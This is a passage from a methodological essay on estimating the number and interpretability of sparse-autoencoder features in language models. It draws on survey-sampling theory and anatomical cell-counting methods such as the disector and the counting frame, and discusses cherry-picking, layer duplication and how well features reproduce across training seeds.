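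Participants who saw photographs as the example images answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences between models were small, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

Zimmermann and colleagues had good reasons for using a small sample. In a pilot study, two models had differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. They calculated that detecting a difference of this size would take 86 units per model, and settled on 84 so that the trials would divide evenly among the participants. At that standard deviation, the average of 84 units has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have taken more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

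They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so units in larger layers were less likely to be selected. They did this because later layers typically have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample. If a model had one layer of 64 units, on which people scored 90%, and another of 512 units, on which they scored 70%, picking the layer first would give an average of 80%, while the average over all 576 units would be about 72%. Both averages are valid, but the first weights layers equally and the second weights units equally. Because the inclusion probabilities are known, Horvitz–Thompson weights would convert one into the other. In Clip ResNet, one of the models tested, later layers tended to be easier to interpret, so its average over units is probably higher than the published average over layers.

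In the main experiment, however, participants had to tell apart two images from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range, rather than two random images. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation, performance dropped sharply. It fell almost to chance when the examples were computer-generated images instead of photographs. A random sample of units can therefore still give a misleadingly high score if the researcher tests each unit only on the inputs that activate it most.

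At least one major SAE benchmark, SAEBench, now selects latents at random by default. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that SAEBench's interpretability test draws 1,000 latents uniformly at random and averages their scores. Because this is simple random sampling, the average is an unbiased estimate of the mean score over all the latents in the pool.

Chanin ran the test five times on a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, with new latents each time, and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. When he used the same 1,000 latents in every run, the mean was 0.846 and the standard deviation 0.002. The standard deviation is lower for the fixed set because it leaves out any error from the choice of latents, which is the same in every run. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the mean was 0.829 with the fixed set and 0.820 with changing sets,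 and the standard deviation was 0.003 for both. Five runs are too few to say much about the size of these gaps. Still, a benchmark that always used one fixed set would repeat whatever error the set contained.

Researchers sometimes lose precision by discarding scores they have already computed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes scoring 1,000 latents for each SAE and then reporting the mean of a random 100 of them. This mean is still unbiased, but its standard error is about three times what it would have been with all 1,000.

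### What a chosen sample is worth

It is possible to say exactly how much harm a biased choice does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that for any sample, however somebody obtained it, the sample average differs from the population average by

error = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between the outcome and being in the sample.

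To see why, let Rᵢ be 1 if object i is in the sample and 0 if it isn't, and let yᵢ be its outcome. The sample average is the population average of Rᵢyᵢ, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of yᵢ leaves the covariance of R and y, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation of R and y times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √[f(1 − f)]. Dividing by f gives the formula.

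We can check this with the anatomist's colleague, who always counted the second and third of four slabs holding 10,000, 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 neurons. He sampled half the slabs, so the middle factor is 1. The standard deviation is about 11,180, and the correlation between being counted and the number of neurons is about 0.894. Multiplying these gives an error of 10,000 neurons per slab, or 40,000 for the whole region, which matches the bias in his estimate.

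For a simple random sample, the correlation ρ is zero on average and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), which is about 0.00024 in a dictionary of 16,777,216 latents. A person picking latents by eye has no comparable way to keep ρ small.

Meng also asked how large a simple random sample would have to be to do equally well. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the answer in a convenient form:

effective sample size ≈ [f/(1 − f)] / ρ².

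Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 latents from the dictionary of 16,777,216, so that f is about 0.00006. If ρ is 0.005, her effective sample size is 0.00006/0.000025, or about 2.4. She could estimate the share of interpretable latents about as accurately from two latents chosen at random.

Here, even a correlation of 0.005 reflects strong selection. If half of the dictionary is interpretable, the correlation for a sample of 1,000 can be at most about 0.0077, which happens when every sampled latent is interpretable. A correlation of 0.005 gives an error of about 32 percentage points, so she finds that 82% of her latents are interpretable when the true share is 50%. She would have to be nearly five times as likely to pick an interpretable latent as an uninterpretable one, which seems quite possible for someone browsing for good examples.

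The same correlation can also represent a much milder bias. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it in a large survey. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, this produces an error of about 2.5 points. A random sample of about 400 people would be about as accurate.

Suppose again that half the dictionary is interpretable, and that a researcher picks 1,000 latents. If she is twice as likely to pick an interpretable latent as an uninterpretable one, two thirds of her sample will be interpretable, and it will estimate the interpretable fraction about as accurately as nine random latents would. If she is only 10% more likely to pick an interpretable latent, her sample will be about as accurate as 300 random ones.

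Looking at more latents doesn't reduce the bias if her preferences stay the same. With the nearly fivefold preference, her 95% interval from 1,000 latents would run from about 80% to 85%. With 100,000 latents, it would be less than half a percentage point wide and still centred near 82%. Meng calls this growing confidence in a biased estimate the Big Data Paradox.

She can't estimate ρ from her own sample either, because it contains only latents that she picked and none that she passed over. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes the correlation as the only one of the three factors that an analyst controls. With a complete dictionary, she can easily control it by sampling latents at random. A sample of 100 would take her less than two hours at a minute each, and its standard error would be at most 5 percentage points.

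The correlation between whether a latent is selected and whether it has the property being studied depends on the property as well as the sample. Latents that a researcher picked for being easy to understand might be close to a random sample for an unrelated property, such as having an even row number, but she would need to justify that assumption for each property.

### The dispute over cherry-picking

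Critics of interpretability research have long objected to hand-picked examples. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warned that judging results by looking at pictures invites cherry-picking, whether or not the researcher intends it. It argued that researchers too often assume, without checking, that an example represents the phenomenon it illustrates. Even the input that activates a neuron most strongly can be a poor guide to what the neuron responds to. The paper gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the image that most strongly activates this neuron might produce a plain grey square.

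Multiple testing is also a problem. A large network contains a huge number of groups of neurons that might look like a circuit. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 meaningless groups, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck. About ten will pass, and if she publishes the best one without mentioning the others, it may look convincing. The choice of task raises the same worry when a paper doesn't explain why that task was chosen and how many others were tried.

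Cherry-picking can also skew research over time. If researchers judge methods by their best examples, they have an incentive to improve the best case but little incentive to improve the average or the worst. This matters for safety because an auditor who needs to know why a model gave a dangerous answer can't switch to a prompt that is easier to explain.

The usual defence is that one good example is enough to show that something exists. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, evidence that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas. To test this, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then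 answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, and it would be just as good if they had first tried a hundred other prompts and learned nothing from them.

I find this defence convincing as far as existence goes, provided that the example itself holds up.

The number of failed attempts does matter if the example might be a fluke, as with the 1,000 meaningless groups. Checking for a fluke requires a fresh test of the chosen example rather than a random sample of other examples. Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their validation experiments only after selecting their case studies, and they finalised their labels for groups of features before measuring the effects of changing those features.

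They also argue, less convincingly, that qualitative investigations like theirs are ultimately the best way to judge a method's value, just as we judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. That is reasonable for a tool meant for discovery, but people also want to use these tools to check whether a model is safe, and then it matters how often the tools fail.

### Which claims need a random sample

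Whether a convenience sample is good enough depends on the claim. It can show that a model has a certain latent, or that it uses a certain mechanism on a certain prompt. It can also refute a general claim, since one clear case of planning disproves that a model never plans. For these purposes a deliberate search is much better than a random sample, because a random sample will usually miss a very rare kind of latent that someone who knows what to look for might find in minutes.

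Searching is also a good way to come up with hypotheses. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, such as the qualities of a headline that predict how many readers engage with it. A researcher can find such a concept by any method, as long as she then tests it on headlines that were not used in the search.

Claims about shares and totals are different because they also cover objects that the researcher hasn't examined. Examples are "most latents are interpretable", "the dictionary has about 10 million interpretable latents" and "the method explains a quarter of prompts". Without known inclusion probabilities, she needs some other reason to believe that the unexamined objects resemble the ones she has seen. She also needs such a reason to compare the averages of two dictionaries, unless she can show that her selection favoured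 both equally. It may not have, because one dictionary may have more eye-catching latents at the top of its list.

Claims of absence are the hardest to support. If a researcher searches by hand for latents about nerve agents and finds none, the dictionary may have none, or she may have looked in the wrong places. If she instead checks a random sample of 1,000 latents and finds none, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 50,000 of the 16.8 million latents are about nerve agents. That limit is about 0.3% of the dictionary, and if 0.3% of latents had the property, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. To show that there are none, she would have to check every latent, though a single example found by any method would disprove a claim of absence.

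## Counting each object once

Each latent in a dictionary has its own row, so a researcher can count each one once by counting rows. Anatomists have no such list of cells. They find cells by cutting tissue into slices, and a cell that extends through several slices can be counted in each one. The same problem arises when a researcher finds features by reading text or going through a model's layers, because one feature can be active on many tokens and present in many layers.

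### Why slices favour large cells

An anatomist cuts a block of tissue into 100 slices and examines every tenth, starting with a random one of the first ten. A large cell that extends through four slices has a 4 in 10 chance of appearing in her sample, while a small cell that fits within one slice has a 1 in 10 chance. If the block holds 500 of each kind, she expects to see 200 large cells and 50 small ones. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 2,500 cells, 80% of them large, but the block holds 1,000, and half are large.

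Looking at all 100 slices would give her the same wrong answer, so a bigger sample doesn't help. The trouble is that she is counting profiles, the outlines that cells leave on a slice. Ochs and Schipke warn that profiles measure the height of cells and not their number. For very thin slices, Cruz-Orive gives the relation as

profiles per unit of area = cells per unit of volume × average height of a cell.

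### The disector

The disector works by counting the tops of cells, since each cell has only one. The anatomist takes two neighbouring slices, a reference section and a look-up section, and counts only the cells that appear in the first but not the second.

Suppose the look-up section is always the slice above. A large cell in slices 41 to 44 can be counted only in slice 41, because the slice above each of the others also contains it. It therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being counted, the same as a small cell. She should now expect to count 50 of each kind, and multiplying by ten gives the correct total of 1,000.

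*The Automatic Proportionator Estimator Is Highly Efficient for Estimation of Total Number* recommends swapping the two sections and counting again. In the second pass, the anatomist counts the bottoms of other cells. This gives about twice as many counts from the same pair, so the anatomist halves the result. The paper also recommends counting a small, clearly visible part that each cell has only one of, usually the nucleus.

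The sections have to be close together, or a small cell could lie unseen between them. Napper (2018), in *Total Number Is Important*, gives a maximum distance of about a third of the height of the smallest object. She also requires each object to have a single top. A horseshoe standing on its bend has two, and the disector would count it twice. Cruz-Orive describes a more general rule for such shapes:

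number of objects = ½ × (islands − bridges + holes).

As one moves through the slices, an island is a place where a piece appears or ends, a bridge is where two pieces join, and a hole is where an enclosed cavity starts or ends. The horseshoe has three islands (two tips and the bottom of the bend) and one bridge, so the count is ½ × (3 − 1) = 1. The rule assumes that no object has a tunnel through it or a cavity inside it.

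### The counting frame

A slice usually holds too many cells to count, so the anatomist places small square frames on it at random and counts the cells inside them. Cells on the edge of a frame cause another size bias. Counting every profile that touches a frame overrepresents large profiles, and counting only those wholly inside overrepresents small ones.

Hans Jørgen Gundersen published the usual solution in 1977. The left and bottom edges of the frame are forbidden lines, and so are two lines that extend them, one upwards from the top left corner and one downwards from the bottom right corner. The anatomist counts a profile if any part of it is inside the frame and no part touches a forbidden line.

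This works because, if identical frames tiled the whole slice, each profile would be counted in exactly one of them, however large or oddly shaped it was. To find that frame, we take the leftmost column of frames that the profile reaches, then the lowest frame it reaches in that column.

The extra lines matter for curved profiles, which might leave a frame through the top and then bend left into the next column. Without the upward line, the anatomist would count such a profile twice, once in the frame where it started and once in the frame where it ended. To check for this, the anatomist has to see some way past the frame, and *Evaluation of Brachial Plexus Using Combined Stereological Techniques of Diffusion Tensor Imaging* recommends leaving a "guard area" around it.

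Anatomists use both rules together. *Cell Counting in Human Endobronchial Biopsies* counted stained cells in slices 2 micrometres thick only if they touched no forbidden line and were absent from the look-up section. The disector assigns each cell to one slice, and the frame assigns it to one place in that slice. William R. Thompson, the early proponent of the disector rule, also suggested counting the pancreatic islets whose centres lay in a slab of tissue. When each object is counted by a single point like this, all objects have the same inclusion probability, so the fractionator's simple division gives an unbiased count.

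### Features that fire often look more numerous

For a researcher who finds features by reading tokens, how often a feature becomes active, or fires, plays the part of a cell's height. Suppose a layer has 100 features, of which 90 fire on 1 token in 1,000 and 10 fire on 1 token in 10. The researcher draws 100 tokens independently and lists every feature that fires at least once. A feature that fires on a share q of tokens appears on her list with probability

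π = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

where n is the number of tokens. For the rare features this is about 9.5%, so she should expect to find about 8.6 of the 90. She will almost certainly find all 10 of the common ones. They make up 54% of her list but only 10% of the features in the layer.

With a single token, 92% of the features she could expect to see would be common ones. The share falls to 15% with 1,000 tokens and is very close to the true 10% with 10,000. This bias shrinks as the sample grows, unlike the bias from counting profiles, because she lists each feature only once however often it fires. But some features fire far less than once in 1,000 tokens, and she would need many more tokens for those.

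She can correct the list by weighting each feature by 1/π. Each rare feature she finds then counts as 10.5 features, so the 8.6 she finds on average add up to the full 90. The weights depend on each feature's q, which she can't estimate reliably from the same 100 tokens. A rare feature that happened to fire once would seem to have a rate of 1 in 100, ten times its real rate. With weights based on such rates, her estimate for the rare kind would average about 13 instead of 90. She needs to estimate q from a separate, much larger body of the same kind of text.

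The formula also assumes that tokens are independent. A feature for chess openings might fire 30 times in one article and never in the next thousand, so 100 tokens from one article are much less likely to reveal it than 100 tokens from 100 articles. Weighting cannot recover a feature that never fires on the kind of text being sampled.

Real features differ in this way. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. Latents that reappeared in nearly every SAE fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, while latents that reappeared in almost none fired on 0.18%. If a dictionary held equal numbers of each, 71% of the latents active on a random token would be reproducible. Judging the dictionary by the latents active on random tokens would therefore overestimate its reproducibility.

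### A disector for layers

Layers cause a bias even more like the one from slices. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so an early layer's output can persist through many later layers. A researcher who trains a separate SAE on each layer may therefore find the same feature repeatedly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features persist for five layers and combine partway through to form a third. Training a separate SAE on each layer would produce a count of 13 features instead of three.

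Nobody seems to have published a disector for layers, so the one described here was constructed for this report. The researcher picks layers at random, as an anatomist picks slices, and uses the layer before each one as its look-up section. She counts a latent only if the previous layer's dictionary has no match for it. A feature that persists from layer 9 to layer 20 can then be counted only in layer 9.

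Suppose the model has 32 layers and she takes every eighth from a random start, which gives her layers 5, 13, 21 and 29. In these she finds 900, 700, 500 and 300 latents without a match in the layer before. Her estimate is

8 × (900 + 700 + 500 + 300) = 19,200 features.

She needs only eight of the 32 dictionaries, the four sampled ones and the four just before them. If they are large, she can examine a random 1 in 64 of the rows in each sampled layer and multiply by 64 as well. But she must search the whole previous dictionary for matches, because if she searched only a sample of it, nearly every latent would look new.

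Every feature in the first layer counts as new, because no layer comes before it. If layer 1 holds 6,000 features, it adds 48,000 to the estimate when the random start lands there and nothing otherwise. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is large. It would be better to count layer 1 every time, with a weight of 1, and sample only from the other 31 layers. The 19,200 would then cover only features that begin after layer 1.

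### What counts as a match

An anatomist can usually see whether two profiles belong to the same cell, but researchers comparing latents in different layers have to choose a measure of similarity and a threshold. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through the 12-layer GPT-2 small and correlated the activations of latents in neighbouring layers. They treated two latents as the same feature if the correlation was at least 0.95. A feature for the word "panic" met this threshold through six layers in a row. But more than half of the latents in each layer had no counterpart in the layer before, and in later layers the share rose to 80%.

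These shares give a rough disector count. The 12 dictionaries have 24,576 latents each, or about 295,000 in total. If half of the latents in every layer after the first were new, there would be about 160,000 distinct features, or about 240,000 if 80% were new.

These figures depend heavily on the threshold. Balcells and colleagues adjusted it by judging whether GPT-3.5's explanations for pairs of latents meant the same thing. But they found some pairs with correlations above 0.99 whose explanations differed because one was wrong, such as an explanation about cushioning for a latent that represented the word "pad". Errors like this make identical features look different, so they may have led the team to set the threshold too high and count too many latents as new.

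Other researchers use quite different thresholds. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows features through training instead of through layers and accepts a correlation of 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues require a cosine similarity of 0.7 between the directions that two latents add to the reconstruction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). These measures aren't interchangeable, but the range suggests that nobody has a well-founded value yet.

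Small matching errors can add up to a large overcount. If a feature persists through m layers and the researcher misses each true match with probability e, the disector will on average count that feature

1 + (m − 1) × e

times. For a feature that lasts ten layers, missing 5% of the matches gives 1.45 counts instead of 1. False matches cause the opposite error, because they hide features that are really new. The researcher could estimate both error rates by carefully checking a random sample of her decisions.

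She also shouldn't force every latent to have a partner, because then no latent would ever count as new. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired all the latents of one layer with all those of the next, using the pairing that made their SAE weights most similar overall. They acknowledge that some features don't fit a one-to-one pairing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that two ways of making such pairings can largely agree even when few of the pairs are strongly similar. The researcher therefore needs a similarity threshold for the disector, however she finds the best candidate.

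The published method closest to the look-up rule comes from Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For each latent in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, they searched for the most similar direction in the previous layer and in the outputs of the current layer's components. They called a latent "newborn" if it resembled one of those outputs but nothing in the previous layer. To test the matches, they removed the matched predecessor from the model's activations and checked whether the latent switched off. Removing the best match worked much better than removing a random choice from the top five.

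Laptev and colleagues concluded that fewer new features appear in the later layers, while Balcells and colleagues found that more do. The two studies used different models and measures, but frequency bias might also contribute to the disagreement. Balcells and colleagues counted each latent once, whereas Laptev and colleagues drew random tokens and classified every latent active on them, which gives latents that fire often more influence on their percentages. If features that persist across layers also fire more often, this sampling would understate the share of new ones.

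Latents that point in similar directions can still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches latents between SAEs trained with different random seeds, and recommends reporting both how many pairs point the same way and how many have the same effect on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs with the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so matches may be less reliable in earlier layers.

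### Drift, gaps and uneven dictionaries

Features can change gradually across layers. When Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of matched latents in Gemma 2, the similarity declined slowly but remained significant for about five layers. The disector handles slow drift well because it compares only adjacent layers. If a feature's direction turns a little at random in each layer, so that its directions in adjacent layers have a cosine similarity of 0.9, its directions in the first and eleventh layers will have a similarity of only about 0.35. The disector would still count one feature, whereas a direct comparison of those two layers would find two.

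Faster drift is a problem if the researcher matches features by direction. Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions shift substantially across layers, even where the feature stays strong. One feature persisted through all 18 layers of a model while its direction changed rapidly. A disector might count that feature many times if it matched directions, but could count it once if it matched activations.

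*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models of gene activity in single cells and found that only 2–3% of latents had a match in the next layer. A layer disector using these matches would count nearly every latent as new, so its total would be almost the same as the number of latents. The low match rate is hard to interpret because the paper matched latents by direction, and some features may have persisted in the next layer with a different direction.

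Features that vanish and return are a more serious difficulty, because they break the rule that each object has a single top. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) tested for latents from a language model's early layers in its later ones. The latents weakened sharply in the middle layers and partly re-emerged near the output. The disector would count such a feature twice. An anatomist can correct the double count of a horseshoe-shaped object by subtracting the bridge where its arms join, but no bridge between the feature's two appearances is visible in any layer.

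The researcher could instead count a latent only if it has no match in any earlier layer. For layer 29, this means searching 28 dictionaries instead of one. Drift also becomes a problem again, because a feature that reappears after 20 layers may have a different direction. Matching by activations seems better for such long gaps.

Sometimes a feature seems to be missing only because an SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues tested this for features that seemed to disappear by looking for their directions in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of them, and suggest that the features may have split or merged with others. This is encouraging, but they tested only latents with no close relative in the next layer, which is a stricter condition than a correlation below 0.95. A layer disector would also need the reverse test, looking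 for apparently new features in the unreconstructed part of the previous layer's activations.

Dictionaries that differ in how many latents are active at once are also harder to match. Balagansky and colleagues found almost no matched pairs with the same meaning in the first layers of Gemma 2, and the number began to rise only after the tenth layer. In the first five layers, the average number of active latents per token ranged from 59 to 141 across the SAEs. When they chose SAEs with more similar averages, their matches predicted the next layer's activations better. Training the SAEs for a layer disector with the same settings therefore reduces the risk of mistaking a change in the dictionary for a change in the model.

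### Weighting by the number of places

Instead of looking for the one place where a feature begins, the researcher can count it wherever she finds it and divide by the number of places where she could have found it. If a feature appears in m layers, each appearance in her sample counts as 1/m. With every eighth layer sampled, the estimate is

8 × Σ 1/m, summed over all appearances in the sample.

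Each of the m appearances has a 1 in 8 chance of being in the sample and contributes 8/m if it is, so the feature contributes exactly 1 on average. Suppose the four sampled layers hold 2,000 latents whose features appear in one layer and 1,600 whose features appear in four. The weights add up to 2,000 + 1,600/4 = 2,400, and the estimate is again 8 × 2,400 = 19,200 features. Without the weights, the estimate would be 8 × 3,600 = 28,800.

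This method works even when a feature begins more than once. A feature present in layers 1 to 3 and again in layers 28 to 32 occupies eight layers and counts once, as long as the researcher recognises it when it reappears. The method can also be more precise. A feature that fills eight consecutive layers contributes exactly 1 whichever start she draws, while under the disector it contributes 8 for one start and 0 for the other seven.

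The disadvantage is that she has to follow every sampled latent through all the layers where it might appear. Thompson proposed a similar method for pancreatic islets that measured their height on a series of slices. According to Cruz-Orive, a researcher used it to count synapses in 1988, but it was too slow to stay in use. Time is less of a problem for networks, because once the SAEs exist, a computer can compare a few thousand latents with every dictionary fairly quickly. Matching errors affect both methods, however. If a missed match splits one feature into two shorter ones, the weighted count will include it twice.

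Some newer methods connect layers during training, so researchers don't have to match latents afterwards. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the features of each layer to predict those of the next. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoders use a single dictionary for many layers. Each feature then has one row again, so a researcher could draw rows at random. At large budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to do equally well on the training objective. Crosscoders also don't settle what counts as the same feature, because training merges latents whenever that improves the balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features.

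## What counts as one feature, and how many are not yet listed

Unlike cells, features may not exist independently of how we count them. If two anatomists disagree about how many cells a piece of tissue contains, they can re-examine the tissue to find out who was wrong. But two researchers can train SAEs on the same layer of the same model and get different lists of latents, with no obvious way to show which list is right.

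### Two seeds, two lists

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order. Each latent has one direction that it reads from the model's activations and another that it writes into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one twice, once by each kind of direction, to make the average similarity as high as possible. They called a latent shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

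Many of the other latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are quite interpretable. One, which they chose for its explanation's high score of 0.865 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE responded to single characters or short strings inside longer words. On average, latents found in more SAEs had better explanations. Still, a single SAE probably misses some interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

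They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. With nine in total, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that keeps falling towards zero.

The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 overlapped more. On average, a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time, but few latents were close to that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more, which may explain part of the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the directions that latents write, which is an easier test.

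### How the training recipe changes the overlap

The overlap depends heavily on how long the SAEs train. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the share of strictly matched latents for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tracked SAEs trained on Pythia 70M from three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. Among latents in either group that fired often enough to measure, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

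Different seeds still produced different lists when Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappeared across seeds levelled off at about 8%.

Stability also depends on how many latents can be active on each token. After a billion tokens, 64% of all latents in Lim and colleagues' SAEs were stable when 64 could be active, 56% when 128 could, and only 3.4% when 256 could. Most latents in the last dictionary hardly ever fired, but even among those that fired more often, only about 16% were stable.

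In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an older type of SAE, which penalises latent activity instead of fixing the number of active latents, had almost no unstable latents. It also reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% to 86% of their variance, compared with 89% for the standard type. A researcher can therefore get almost any overlap by changing how the SAE is trained, while studying the same model.

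### One plane, several sets of latents

When a latent from one SAE doesn't reappear in a second, the second SAE may lack that feature, or it may represent the same information with different latents. Suppose a model stores some information in a two-dimensional plane of its activation space. An SAE can cover the plane with three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart, because every point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. A second SAE can cover it equally well with three latents rotated by 60 degrees. Each of these is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the first SAE, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. If a match requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, none of them match, and a researcher who pools the latents from both SAEs counts six features.

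Suppose a third SAE has its latents turned by 30 degrees. Each latent is then 30 degrees from its neighbours in both of the other SAEs, a cosine similarity of 0.87, so it matches both. If the researcher starts her pooled list with the third SAE, she discards the other two sets as duplicates and ends up with three features. If she starts with the first SAE, she ends up with six. Her count depends on the order in which she reads the lists, which could not happen with cells.

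Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in real SAEs. The latents that almost never reappeared were concentrated in a part of activation space with fewer effective dimensions than the part the stable latents occupied. The main directions of this part in one SAE also approximated the unstable latents of the other SAEs well. To check that the explanation could work, they made artificial data from 100 known features, 80 with their own directions and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises the same way.

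*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) provides further evidence that SAEs trained with different seeds recombine the same material. Li wrote each latent's direction in one SAE as a sum of a few directions from an SAE with another seed, and a single direction was enough for only 20% of them. Li also tried to reconstruct one SAE pair's graph of influences between two layers from another pair's graph, and recovered 57% of it using such sums, compared with 22% when each latent could have only one partner.

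However, Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary reappeared more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave an SAE more freedom in placing its latents. They also checked whether the crowded latents were matching nearby directions by accident. The activations of matched latents typically had a correlation of 0.90, while those of a latent and its second-best match were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence that latents that reappear are the same latents, but weaker evidence about those that don't.

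The unstable latents seem to affect the model's predictions less than the stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a given number of stable latents from the reconstruction harmed the predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

### Larger dictionaries

The features also change with the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Training favours using few active latents, and the larger SAE needs only one for a blue square, while the smaller one needs two. This makes it hard to say whether the model has six features or nine.

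Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse because they repeated information it already had. Some of the repetitive latents were finer versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, a pattern known as feature splitting. In an earlier study, for example, a latent for base64 text had split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Other repetitive latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, like the blue square.

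Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and are unsure whether any basic set of features exists.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a unique list of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features that occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that the list of atomic features is then unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. Their theory also predicts that SAEs find the most common atomic features first, so the features of a small SAE should reappear in larger ones.

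They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger one. They also found broad features, such as one for words beginning with "a", that weakened at medium sizes and recovered at larger ones.

This is the best evidence so far that some features exist independently of any particular dictionary. But only about 2,900 latents persisted, about 2% of the size of the largest dictionary. It is quite possible that a model has a core of common features that every SAE finds and a much larger number of rarer, less well-defined ones. Even if the theory is right and a true total exists, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg regard it as unknown and probably very large.

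### Which count to report

A researcher can avoid these difficulties by counting the latents in one named dictionary. But "this SAE, with this seed, has about 10 million interpretable latents" does not imply "the model has about 10 million interpretable features". Another seed or a larger dictionary might give a different number, and a researcher could not discover this by sampling only from the first dictionary.

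She could make a somewhat broader claim by counting only latents that reappear. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8,600 of the 16,384 latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. This kind of count describes what a training recipe reliably finds in a model, rather than what a single run found. She could estimate the count by drawing a few hundred latents at random and checking for each one in SAEs trained with new random seeds. The result would still depend on the recipe and the threshold for a match.

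Anyone counting all of a model's features would have to include those that no dictionary lists. Ecologists have a similar problem with animals they never catch, and they have several methods for estimating how many there are.

### Capture and recapture

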